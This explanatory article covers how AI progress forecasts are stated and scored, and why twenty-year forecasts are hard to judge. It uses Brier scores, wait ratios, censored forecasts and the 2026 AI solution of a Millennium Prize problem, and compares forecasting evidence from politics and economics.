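# Why twenty-year forecasts of AI progress are unreliable, and how short-range forecasts compare

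## What a forecast of AI progress states and how it is scored

An AI forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence systems will acquire particular abilities, or how capable they will be at a particular time. Researchers have published such estimates since the 1950s. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes the main methods now in use: surveys of experts, platforms and markets that pool many people's predictions, models that project from growth in computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends.

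A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it concerns. A forecast made in January 2026 about January 2046 has a horizon of twenty years. Many short-range forecasts of AI concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. MMLU, for example, tests expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects. When it appeared in 2020, the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

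### Dates, levels and probabilities

Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores forecasts from the public, says its questions generally ask whether an event will happen by some date, when it will happen, or what value a quantity will have by a date. The answers are, respectively, a probability, a date forecast and a level forecast.

An invented case shows how they relate. On 1 January 2020 the best AI system scores 40% on a benchmark of engineering problems, and a forecaster considers when some system will first score 90%. The forecaster's beliefs look like this:

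| Date | Probability that a system has scored 90% before then |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 10% |
| 1 January 2027 | 25% |
| 1 January 2030 | 50% |
| 1 January 2036 | 75% |
| 1 January 2050 | 90% |

A forecast of AI progress can give a probability, a date or a level. A probability forecast gives the chance that something will happen by a certain date, such as a 25% chance that a system will score 90% on a benchmark before 2027. A date forecast gives the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, such as around the start of 2030 for the first score of 90%. A level forecast predicts the best score on record at a certain date, such as about 90% at the start of 2030.

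A forecast of when AI will reach a given score and a forecast of the best score at a given date should express the same beliefs. The best score on record can never fall, so "the first 90% score comes before 2030" and "the best score at the start of 2030 is at least 90%" must have the same probability. A forecaster who gives the start of 2030 as the median date for the first 90% score, and 70% as the median best score at that time, has contradicted themselves. The two forms differ in what can be learned from them afterwards. If the best score at the start of 2030 is 88%, a forecast of 90% for that date was nearly right, but the error in the forecast of when 90% would be reached is still unknown and could be a month or a decade.

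The probability that an event happens by a given date is cumulative, so it cannot fall as the date moves later. If an event has a probability *f* of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, its probability over *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63.4% over a century. People get this wrong if they add the yearly figures, which gives 100%, or average them, which gives 1%. An event with a 5% yearly chance has a 64% chance of happening within twenty years.

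### Medians and intervals

The forecaster's median date, here 1 January 2030, splits the probability in half. An interval gives a range and the probability that the truth lies inside it. In the table, half the probability falls between 2027 and 2036, so that range is a 50% interval, and 2025 to 2050 is an 80% interval. The 80% interval reaches five years before the median and twenty years after it. Lopsided intervals are common for dates because an event cannot happen earlier than now but can be delayed indefinitely or never happen.

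For that reason the median usually differs from the mode, the single most likely year. In the table the probability is densest between 2027 and 2030, so the mode comes before the median. The two are easy to confuse. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes very fast progress centred on 2027. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by a member of the team, explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year for the "intelligence explosion", a runaway speed-up of AI progress, but that his median had already moved to 2028. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians, which made the change of view look larger than it was. The team corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, and conceded that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

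"Median" can also mean the middle answer across a group of people, with half the respondents on either side. Platforms and surveys often report this kind of median. Metaculus calculates its community prediction this way, with more weight on recent forecasts. A median across people can be 2040 even when hardly anyone in the group thinks 2040 is especially likely.

### Base rates, the Brier score and calibration

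A forecaster with no specific information about an event can start from its base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. The base rate depends on which events the forecaster counts as similar. Tetlock and colleagues asked experts in 1988 and 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. They chose countries with a plausible route to a bomb, and over 25 years the answer to 5 of their 42 questions was "yes", a base rate of 12%. If they had included all 200 or so of the world's states, the rate would have been far lower. Choosing similar events is harder for forecasts of AI. Machines have never become able to do all human work, so any base rate has to come from events that resemble that one, and forecasters can reasonably disagree about which do.

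The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

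Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper. The logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper. Its penalty for misplaced certainty has no limit, so a person who puts 0% on an event that then occurs gets an infinitely bad score. Tetlock and colleagues prefer it for catastrophes, where society most wants forecasters to avoid giving tiny probabilities to events that then happen.

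Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and about 80% of the forecaster's 80% intervals contain the true value. To measure calibration, researchers sort forecasts into bins by probability. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which tests AI systems as forecasters, uses ten bins of equal width and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of its questions whose answer was yes.

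Calibration alone is a weak test. If three of ten events happen, forecaster A, who gives each event a 30% chance, is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.21. Forecaster B, who gives 90% to the three that happen and 10% to the seven that do not, has a better score of 0.01. B is slightly miscalibrated, since all the 90% events happened, but only B's forecasts distinguish the events that happened from those that did not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns of this problem and recommends reporting calibration together with the Brier and logarithmic scores.

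Raw Brier scores depend heavily on which questions people answer, and this affects any comparison of horizons. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b* can expect a score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.0475 when 5% of the events happen and 0.25 when half do. *Pitfalls* gives the example of a test with fifty rare-event questions and fifty coin-flip questions. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips scores about 0.125. One who is modestly better than chance on the coin flips but has no skill on the rare events scores about 0.1, which looks better because lower scores are better.

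Lengthening the horizon changes the base rate. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who knows that figure exactly can expect a Brier score of 0.0475 on a one-year question and about 0.23 on a twenty-year question. The second score is nearly five times worse, though the forecaster knows the same thing in both cases. A fair comparison therefore needs a baseline at each horizon, such as the score from forecasting the base rate alone.

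### Terms that can be checked

A forecast can be scored only after its question resolves, which happens when a judge applies the question's written criteria to the facts and declares the answer. On Metaculus, a yes-or-no question can also resolve as ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, or the staff can annul it if events overturn an assumption behind it. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts in either case.

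Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a person who sees the future perfectly could say, from the wording alone, whether the event occurred. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" does badly, because even perfect knowledge of the system would leave open what counts as a goal and who supplied it. The guidelines suggest replacing a broad question with several narrow ones that a published source can settle.

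Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found many of them impossible to grade. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else. Many forecasters also gave no probabilities, which matters because someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Even precisely worded forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and older at about 232 million by 2000, but one of the two sources that researchers found for checking it counted people aged 15 and older, and the two sources disagreed substantially.

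This problem is especially severe for AI forecasts because their most important target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no settled definition. AGI roughly means a system that can do most valuable work as well as people can. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* mentions at least five concrete definitions of "human-level AGI". Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters may have different stages in mind: when a capability first exists in a laboratory, when it is widely used in products, or when it visibly affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

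Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, points out that a benchmark score depends on the system under test and also on the version of the benchmark, the prompts, the computing budget and the marking method, all of which change over the years. Costa compared two versions of a test by METR, an organisation that estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. (METR calls this length a "time horizon", which is unrelated to the forecast horizon.) Across the seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. The sample is small, and the uncertainty runs from just over 2 times to about 2.6 times. Still, a forecast of a specific level written for the old version could look too low on the new one for reasons unrelated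 to AI progress. Benchmarks can also stop separating the best systems, as MMLU did once many of them scored in the high 80s. A forecaster can usually expect a test to survive in recognisable form for one year, but it is unlikely to last for twenty.

### The long wait for feedback

Forecasters improve by making predictions, seeing the results and adjusting, which takes longer when the predictions look further ahead. The best evidence on forecasting skill comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to Kokotajlo's *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics. Muehlhauser reports that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in that tournament, looked one to six months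 ahead. The word "superforecaster", which comes from this work, means a person with a top record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions of under a year or so.

In twenty years, a forecaster can make and learn from forty successive six-month forecasts, but only one twenty-year forecast. A single round teaches little, because one outcome hardly separates good judgment from luck. Suppose the true chance of each event is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score is only 0.01 per question, much smaller than the random variation on any one question. It takes roughly 340 independent questions before the expected gap reaches twice its margin of random error. A tournament of short-range forecasts can supply that many within a few years. A long-range forecaster could write 340 questions in a week, but would have to wait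 twenty years for the answers. The questions also would not be independent, since one surprise in AI research could push dozens of the outcomes in the same direction.

Tetlock and colleagues call the feedback from a single run of history "impoverished". There was no nuclear war between 1997 and 2022, but nobody can tell from that whether the yearly risk was 5% or a billion times smaller. *Hurdles* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year. In every year without a catastrophe, a forecaster who says 0% scores better than one who correctly says 2%, and there is an 82% chance that ten years pass without one. Habits that improve short-range scores, such as expecting little to change, may therefore make long-range forecasts worse, and the forecaster might not find out for decades.

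Researchers can sometimes avoid waiting to score a forecast by posing a question as of a past date and letting the forecaster use only information published before then. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* does this with AI systems. The method works when the forecaster doesn't already know the outcome. That is much harder to ensure for a question set in 2006, because an adult forecaster has lived through the twenty years since, and a language model has been trained on text about them.

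Sarma and colleagues note that no AGI forecast has resolved, and that good calibration on short-range, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-range, vague ones. AI researchers know the subject but have little practice in forecasting, while superforecasters have practice in forecasting but know little about AI. There is no evidence yet to show whose judgment deserves more weight.

For some narrower AI achievements, however, the predicted dates have passed. Some of these forecasts were made decades ahead, and many more were made a year or two ahead. Comparing them can show whether long-range forecasts fail more than short-range ones, and why. The answer can depend on how error is measured. If one forecast predicts a wait of twenty years and misses by ten, and another predicts a wait of two years and misses by one, the first error is ten times larger in years, but both are half the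 predicted wait.

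## Measuring a miss in years and as a share of the wait

Scoring a date forecast takes three dates: when the forecaster made it, when they expected the event, and when the event happened. The predicted wait, *p*, runs from the forecast to the expected date. The actual wait, *a*, runs from the forecast to the event. There are several ways to compare the two:

- Error in years = predicted date − actual date = *p* − *a*
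- Relative error = error in years ÷ predicted wait = (*p* − *a*) / *p*
- Wait ratio = predicted wait ÷ actual wait = *p* / *a*

If the event comes sooner than predicted, the forecast was too slow, its error in years and relative error are positive, and its wait ratio is above 1. If the event comes later, the forecast was too fast, both errors are negative, and the ratio is below 1.

Suppose a forecaster in January 2000 predicts that something will happen in January 2010. The table gives the miss for several actual dates. Its last column is the base-2 logarithm of the wait ratio, or the number of times the actual wait must double to equal the predicted wait.

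| Event happens in January | Error in years | Relative error | Wait ratio | Logarithm of wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | +9 | +90% | 10 | +3.3 |
| 2005 | +5 | +50% | 2 | +1 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | −10 | −100% | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2100 | −90 | −900% | 0.1 | −3.3 |

### Why relative error is lopsided

A forecast event cannot happen before the forecast is made, so a forecast that predicts too long a wait can miss by at most the whole predicted wait, a relative error of 100%. A forecast that predicts too short a wait has no such limit, because the event can take any length of time. The 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years has a relative error of −300%, because it took forty.

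Dividing by the actual wait instead would reverse the problem, because forecasts that were too early could then miss by at most 100%, and forecasts that were too late could miss by any amount. Taking the base-2 logarithm of the predicted wait divided by the actual wait avoids having to choose between the two denominators. An event that takes half the predicted time scores +1, and one that takes twice the predicted time scores −1.

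The choice of measure can change whether a group of forecasts looks too fast or too slow. Suppose two forecasters each predict a ten-year wait, and one event takes five years while the other takes twenty. Their average relative error is −25%, which makes them look too fast, but their average wait ratio is 1.25, which makes them look too slow. The average logarithm of their wait ratios is zero, which makes them look neither too fast nor too slow.

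Relative error also rewards caution. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely to happen in 5 years or in 20. The expected size of the relative error is 150% for an answer of 5 years, 75% for 10, and 37.5% for 20, so a forecaster graded on this measure does best by naming the late date. The other measures don't create this incentive, because any answer from 5 to 20 years has an expected error of 7.5 years and an expected logarithm of size 1.

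### AI and the Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven unsolved mathematical problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced that its AI had solved another, the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the equations for how fluids flow can "blow up". Several groups had forecast when AI would solve such a problem, some further ahead than others.

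In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers who had published at leading venues. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem, was about 2054. The predicted wait was about 29 years, but the actual wait was 21 months, or 1.75 years. The forecast was too slow by about 27 years, a relative error of 94% of the predicted wait. The wait ratio, which is the predicted wait divided by the actual wait, was 29 / 1.75, or about 17.

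This ratio may understate the miss, because an earlier solution to some comparable problem would make the actual wait shorter. Using a later solution makes little difference. *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Port's Estonian commentary on the prizes, describes the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 after working on it with a model from the AI company Anthropic. The wait to that date was 23 months, which gives a ratio of about 15.

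A wait ratio of 17 does not prove bad judgment, because the median alone does not show how unlikely the researchers thought an early solution was. Suppose a researcher with a 29-year median believed that the chance of a solution was the same in every year until one arrived. The probability that the solution takes at most 1/*k* of the median wait is then 1 − 2^(−1/*k*), or about 4% when *k* is 17. The probability that it takes at least *k* times the median wait is 2^(−*k*), or less than one in 100,000 when *k* is 17. These two misses are the same size on a logarithmic scale, but the researcher would have considered the early arrival thousands of times more likely. With beliefs like these, a forecast that was too late by a large factor is weaker evidence against the forecaster than one that was too early by the same factor.

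About a year before OpenAI's announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a panel of 339 experts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, with 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter gave more than 81%.

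If the probability rises steadily between its 2030 and 2040 values, it passes 50% around 2038, which makes the predicted wait about twelve years. The actual wait was about one year, so the predicted wait was about 12 times as long.

The shortest-range forecast came a few weeks or months before the event. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, but he does not give the exact question. If the forecasters answered at the start of July and thought the chance stayed constant over time, 5% in six months implies a median wait of nearly seven years. The event came ten weeks after the start of July.

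| Forecasters | Actual wait | Median predicted wait | Error in years | Relative error | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 21 months | 29 years | 27 | 94% | 17 |
| Expert panel, second half of 2025 | about 1 year | about 12 years | about 11 | about 92% | about 12 |
| Top forecasters, summer 2026 | about 10 weeks | about 7 years | about 6.5 | about 97% | about 35 |

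The error in years shrank as the event approached, but the wait ratio was highest for the forecast made closest to the event. The relative errors are nearly the same because every forecast that is far too slow has a relative error close to 100%. The table doesn't show which group was more skilful, because the groups and questions differed and the last row depends heavily on the assumption that the chance was spread evenly over time.

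The ratio can also grow because forecasters keep the same predicted date as the event approaches. Their error in years stays the same, but the actual wait shrinks towards zero. On Metaculus, the median for a related question was at one point December 2035, about nine years after OpenAI's announcement. If that announcement had settled the question, a forecaster who gave this date when the question opened in October 2024 would have had a wait ratio of about 6. The same forecast would have had a ratio of about 10 if made a year before the announcement, and above 100 if made a month before.

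### What would settle each question

The Metaculus question is still open because its conditions are stricter. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that the AI system work independently and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish the proof or disproof. The median of December 2035 came from only 17 forecasters, who together put a quarter of their probability before 2030 and a quarter after August 2045. The median was December 2033 when 14 people had answered, and with so few forecasters, a few new forecasts can move it by two years.

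OpenAI's solution may meet the independence condition. Port reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours, and that the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute subject expertise. But the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the problem for about a year. According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, they allege that OpenAI learned of their work and raced to publish first. A judge might have to decide whether the AI's work still counts as independent. The Riemann proof is a weaker candidate because Alpöge supplied the initial strategy.

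Neither solution has met the publication condition. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) describes OpenAI's proof as a dense 166-page manuscript that mathematicians believe is correct but find very hard to read, which could lengthen peer review. Any such delay would count towards the actual wait on Metaculus, though it would have little to do with what AI can do.

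The predicted date is earlier when a question drops its conditions about AI. Metaculus showed two other medians beside a question by its user isinlor (2020) on whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem. The median forecast was September 2031 for anyone to solve the next problem, and June 2035 for an independent AI to solve one and publish in a journal. The gap of nearly four years comes from the wording, or from the different people who answered.

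The expert panel's question also depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute. Murphy and colleagues set it to resolve "yes" only on credible reports from the institute that AI, or people with substantial AI help, had found a solution. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's paper, explains that Clay's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to qualify before the end of 2027. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

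If Clay applies these rules, the 2027 question will resolve as "no" even though AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026. The median expert's 10% would have a Brier score of 0.01, which is very good. If OpenAI's announcement had been enough to resolve the question as "yes", the same forecast would have scored 0.81. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that estimate "woefully off", but it may turn out to be an excellent forecast under the panel's rules.

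The answer for 2030 is less clear. Mayland notes that Clay took seven years after publication to announce that the solution to the Poincaré conjecture had met its conditions. A similar delay would push recognition of the Navier–Stokes solution into the 2030s. But the panel's wording refers to reports that a solution has been found, not to the award of the prize, so an earlier statement from Clay might be enough. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* relays a December 2026 interview in which Clay's president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had not decided who should get the prize for the Riemann hypothesis and that its rules predate AI.

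So the expert panel's wait ratio of about 12 measures how far its members misjudged the mathematical achievement, if that is what they were forecasting. Those who read the rules closely may instead have been forecasting how quickly a prize committee would act. Mayland suspects that such fine print lowered the panel's estimates, and that the forecasters may not all have understood the question the same way.

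### Short-range misses

A short-range forecast can miss by few years but by a large share of the predicted wait. Suppose someone predicts that an event is one year away, and it takes two. The error is −1 year, the relative error is −100% and the wait ratio is 0.5. The researchers who expected a solution around 2054 missed by 27 times as many years, but their relative error was slightly smaller, at 94%. The logarithm of the wait ratio gives a more sensible comparison, because on that measure the one-year forecast is off by one factor of two and the researchers' forecast by about four.

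According to Todd, when the leaders of AI companies said that something would happen in six months, it generally took between six and eighteen. When it took eighteen, the forecast was a year too early, with a relative error of −200% and a wait ratio of one third. By relative error, this is more than twice as bad as missing a Millennium solution by 27 years.

Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, came much closer with a remark about the Millennium problems. Mayland recalls him saying at the beginning of 2025 that DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one. AI solved one after about 20 months, which gives a wait ratio of about 0.9. The comparison is generous to Hassabis, since the solution came from a rival company. His remark was also hedged, and nobody asked him for a probability.

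Short-range probability forecasts can be accurate and still give little information about when an event will happen. Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, whether AI would solve one before July 2025. The 73 forecasters put the chance at about 1%, and the answer was no, so the median forecast earned a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. The event came fourteen months after the deadline. Someone who expected it in 2026 and someone who expected it in 2060 could both have given 1% and received the same score.

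Someone planning a twenty-year research programme or a pension needs to know how many years a forecast might be off. The wait ratio is better for comparing forecasters because it adjusts for the length of the forecast. A one-year forecast can never be more than one year too slow, so measuring error in years makes long-range forecasters look worse even if they are equally skilful.

Long-range forecasts can miss by more years than short-range ones but by a smaller share of the wait. Suppose the events in a set of twenty-year forecasts take either 14 or 28 years, and the events in a set of two-year forecasts take either one year or four. The long-range forecasts miss by six or eight years and the short-range ones by one or two. But the long-range forecasts are off by a factor of only about 1.4 in either direction, while the short-range ones are off by a factor of 2.

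### Forecasts that cannot be scored yet

Any tally of AI forecasts made today leaves out most of the long-range ones, and the omission is not random. In 2026, a forecast that something will happen in 2050 can turn out too slow at any moment, because the event could happen tomorrow. Nobody can show that the forecast is too fast until 2050 has passed. There are four possible situations:

| | The event has happened | The event has not happened |
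|---|---|---|
| The predicted date has passed | The miss is known, in either direction | The forecast was too fast, by at least the time since the predicted date |
| The predicted date is still to come | The forecast was too slow, by a known amount | Nobody knows the direction of the miss |

Statisticians call an observation censored when the event has not happened by the end of the study. Dropping censored cases can make good forecasters look badly biased. Suppose a group of perfectly calibrated forecasters made 100 forecasts two years ago, each with a median wait of 25 years and the same chance of the event in every year. About five of the 100 events will have happened by now. Each of those five forecasts was at least 23 years too slow, with a wait ratio of at least 12.5. Anyone who looks only at those five will conclude that the whole group was far too slow, though its probabilities were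 right.

Now suppose the same forecasters also made 100 forecasts with a median wait of one year. After two years, about 50 of these events will have happened in the first year, so those forecasts were too slow. About 25 will have happened in the second year and 25 will not have happened yet, so the other 50 forecasts were too fast. A tally of both sets would make the forecasters look balanced at short range and far too conservative at long range, even though their skill was the same at both.

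This affects the forecasts that people most want to check. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports more results from the December 2024 survey of researchers. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave a median of 2098. Nobody can show that the 2042 date was too early until the 2040s, or that the 2098 date was too early until almost the end of the century.

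Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel expected most panel members to agree by 2050 that artificial general intelligence exists, assuming they would agree at some point before 2100. If most agreed in 2030 instead, the forecast would be about 20 years too late, with a wait ratio of about 6. If most still did not agree in 2049, the forecast could not yet be scored.

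Level forecasts have the same problem when the quantity can only rise. If a forecaster predicts that the best score on a benchmark will be 50% at the end of 2030 and a system scores 70% in 2028, the forecast has already proved too slow. If the forecaster had predicted 90%, nobody could know it was too fast until the end of 2030.

The Millennium Prize forecasts are an example of this selection. They attracted attention in 2026 because AI solved a problem early. If it had not, the researchers' date of 2054 would still be among the many forecasts that nobody can grade. One event with a wait ratio of 17 therefore cannot show that researchers' long-range forecasts are usually too slow.

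Researchers can reduce the bias by counting every question that forecasters answered, including those about events that have not happened. They can then compare the number of events that happened in a given period with the number that the forecasters' probabilities implied. In the invented example, the forecasters expected about five of their 100 long-range events within two years, and five happened. If twenty had happened, researchers would have good reason to think that the forecasters had underestimated the pace of progress, provided that the events did not all result from the same advance in AI.

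Another way is to study forecasts whose predicted dates have all passed, which for twenty-year forecasts means those made by 2006. These can turn out to have predicted progress that was too fast or too slow. But if a predicted event still hasn't happened, the final size of the miss is unknown, and the miss so far grows every year.

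## How accuracy falls with distance in politics, economics and technology

Few twenty-year forecasts of AI have reached their target dates, so most evidence on how accuracy changes with distance comes from other fields. Researchers in politics, economics and technology have scored forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and a few have scored the same people or methods at several horizons.

### Politics: 5, 10 and 25 years ahead

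Tetlock and colleagues designed their study to test two positions against each other. Radical sceptics think that forecasting more than a few years ahead is futile, because events too small for anyone to notice can change the course of history, and they attribute any apparent long-range skill to luck. Moderate meliorists agree that accuracy falls with distance, but think that how fast it falls depends on the subject, because some processes return to balance after a shock. Tetlock has sounded like a sceptic himself, writing in a 2015 book that in his earlier research the accuracy of experts "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser looked up the figures behind that remark and found a smaller drop than he had assumed.

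The study used 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and border changes. The researchers wanted subjects that change slowly but do change, so they kept to kinds of event that happened in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. This ruled out questions that were impossible to answer, such as who would be the American president in 25 years, and questions that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a bomb.

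| Subject and horizon | Share of events that happened | Forecasters' Brier score | Brier score from stating the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.17 |

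The forecasters' error, measured by Brier score, rose by about 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year on borders. Some of this increase is unrelated to skill, because the base rates also rose with the horizon. The last column adjusts for this, but the comparison is demanding because it uses frequencies that nobody knew until 2022.

On borders, the forecasters had about a third less error than the base rate at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth less at 25. Their skill on nuclear weapons did not fall steadily with distance. They did slightly worse than the base rate at 5 years, but had 44% less error at 10 years and 30% less at 25. But the nuclear figures are based on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers, and they account for five "yes" answers because the researchers asked about Pakistan and North Korea in both years.

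Expertise improved forecasts of nuclear proliferation but not of border changes. Specialists in proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, against 0.057 for well-educated generalists. For countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, the specialists had given an average probability of 72% and the generalists 52%. For countries that did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind building a bomb is much better defined than the causes of border changes, so proliferation specialists had firmer knowledge to apply.

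Skill can also slow the decline in accuracy at much shorter horizons. Muehlhauser's review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reproduces a Good Judgment Project chart of how often forecasters leaned towards the right answer. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing.

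Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the study. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. A 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance were therefore recorded the same way. Sceptics can also object that the researchers picked easy questions in a quiet period of history, and they concede that they chose questions to give forecasters a realistic chance of success.

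They tested how much the results depend on luck by rescoring the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the specialists' advantage would have grown slightly. A nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 would have reversed their advantage on the study's separate question about nuclear war. Specialists had put the chance of such a war within ten years at 5% on average, and generalists at 13%. The specialists scored better because no war occurred. If one had, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

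The study supports the meliorists' claim that some long-range forecasting skill exists. It is much weaker evidence for any general rate at which accuracy declines with distance, because it covers only two subjects and a single run of history.

### Economics: 10, 25 and 50 years ahead

Economic records go back far enough to test a forecasting method many times. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, used 136 annual series, most running from the 1870s to 2020. The series cover ten quantities, such as economic growth per person, inflation and interest rates, each for 7 to 18 countries.

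Each of six statistical models used at least 48 years of data to forecast the average of a series over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. The forecast date then moved forward one year at a time until the data ran out. Each forecast came with a 68% interval, and the coverage rate is the share of these intervals that contained the true value.

The best model depended on the quantity. Growth and inflation tend to return to a long-run average, and a model in which they drift back towards it did well. Interest rates and exchange rates can wander a long way without returning. A random walk, which takes the latest value as the best guess for every future year, did well for these. The table gives the median coverage rate across the series, with the range for the middle half of the series in brackets.

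| Kind of quantity and model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to an average; model drifts back to it | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Wanders; random walk | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West judge these models reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but no model well calibrated at 50. The medians stay close to 68% at 25 years, but the spread widens, so there is less reason to trust the interval for any particular country. The data also contain less independent evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the forecast periods overlap. The first forecast used 48 years of records, and the remaining years held at most ten separate 10-year periods, four 25-year periods and two 50-year periods.

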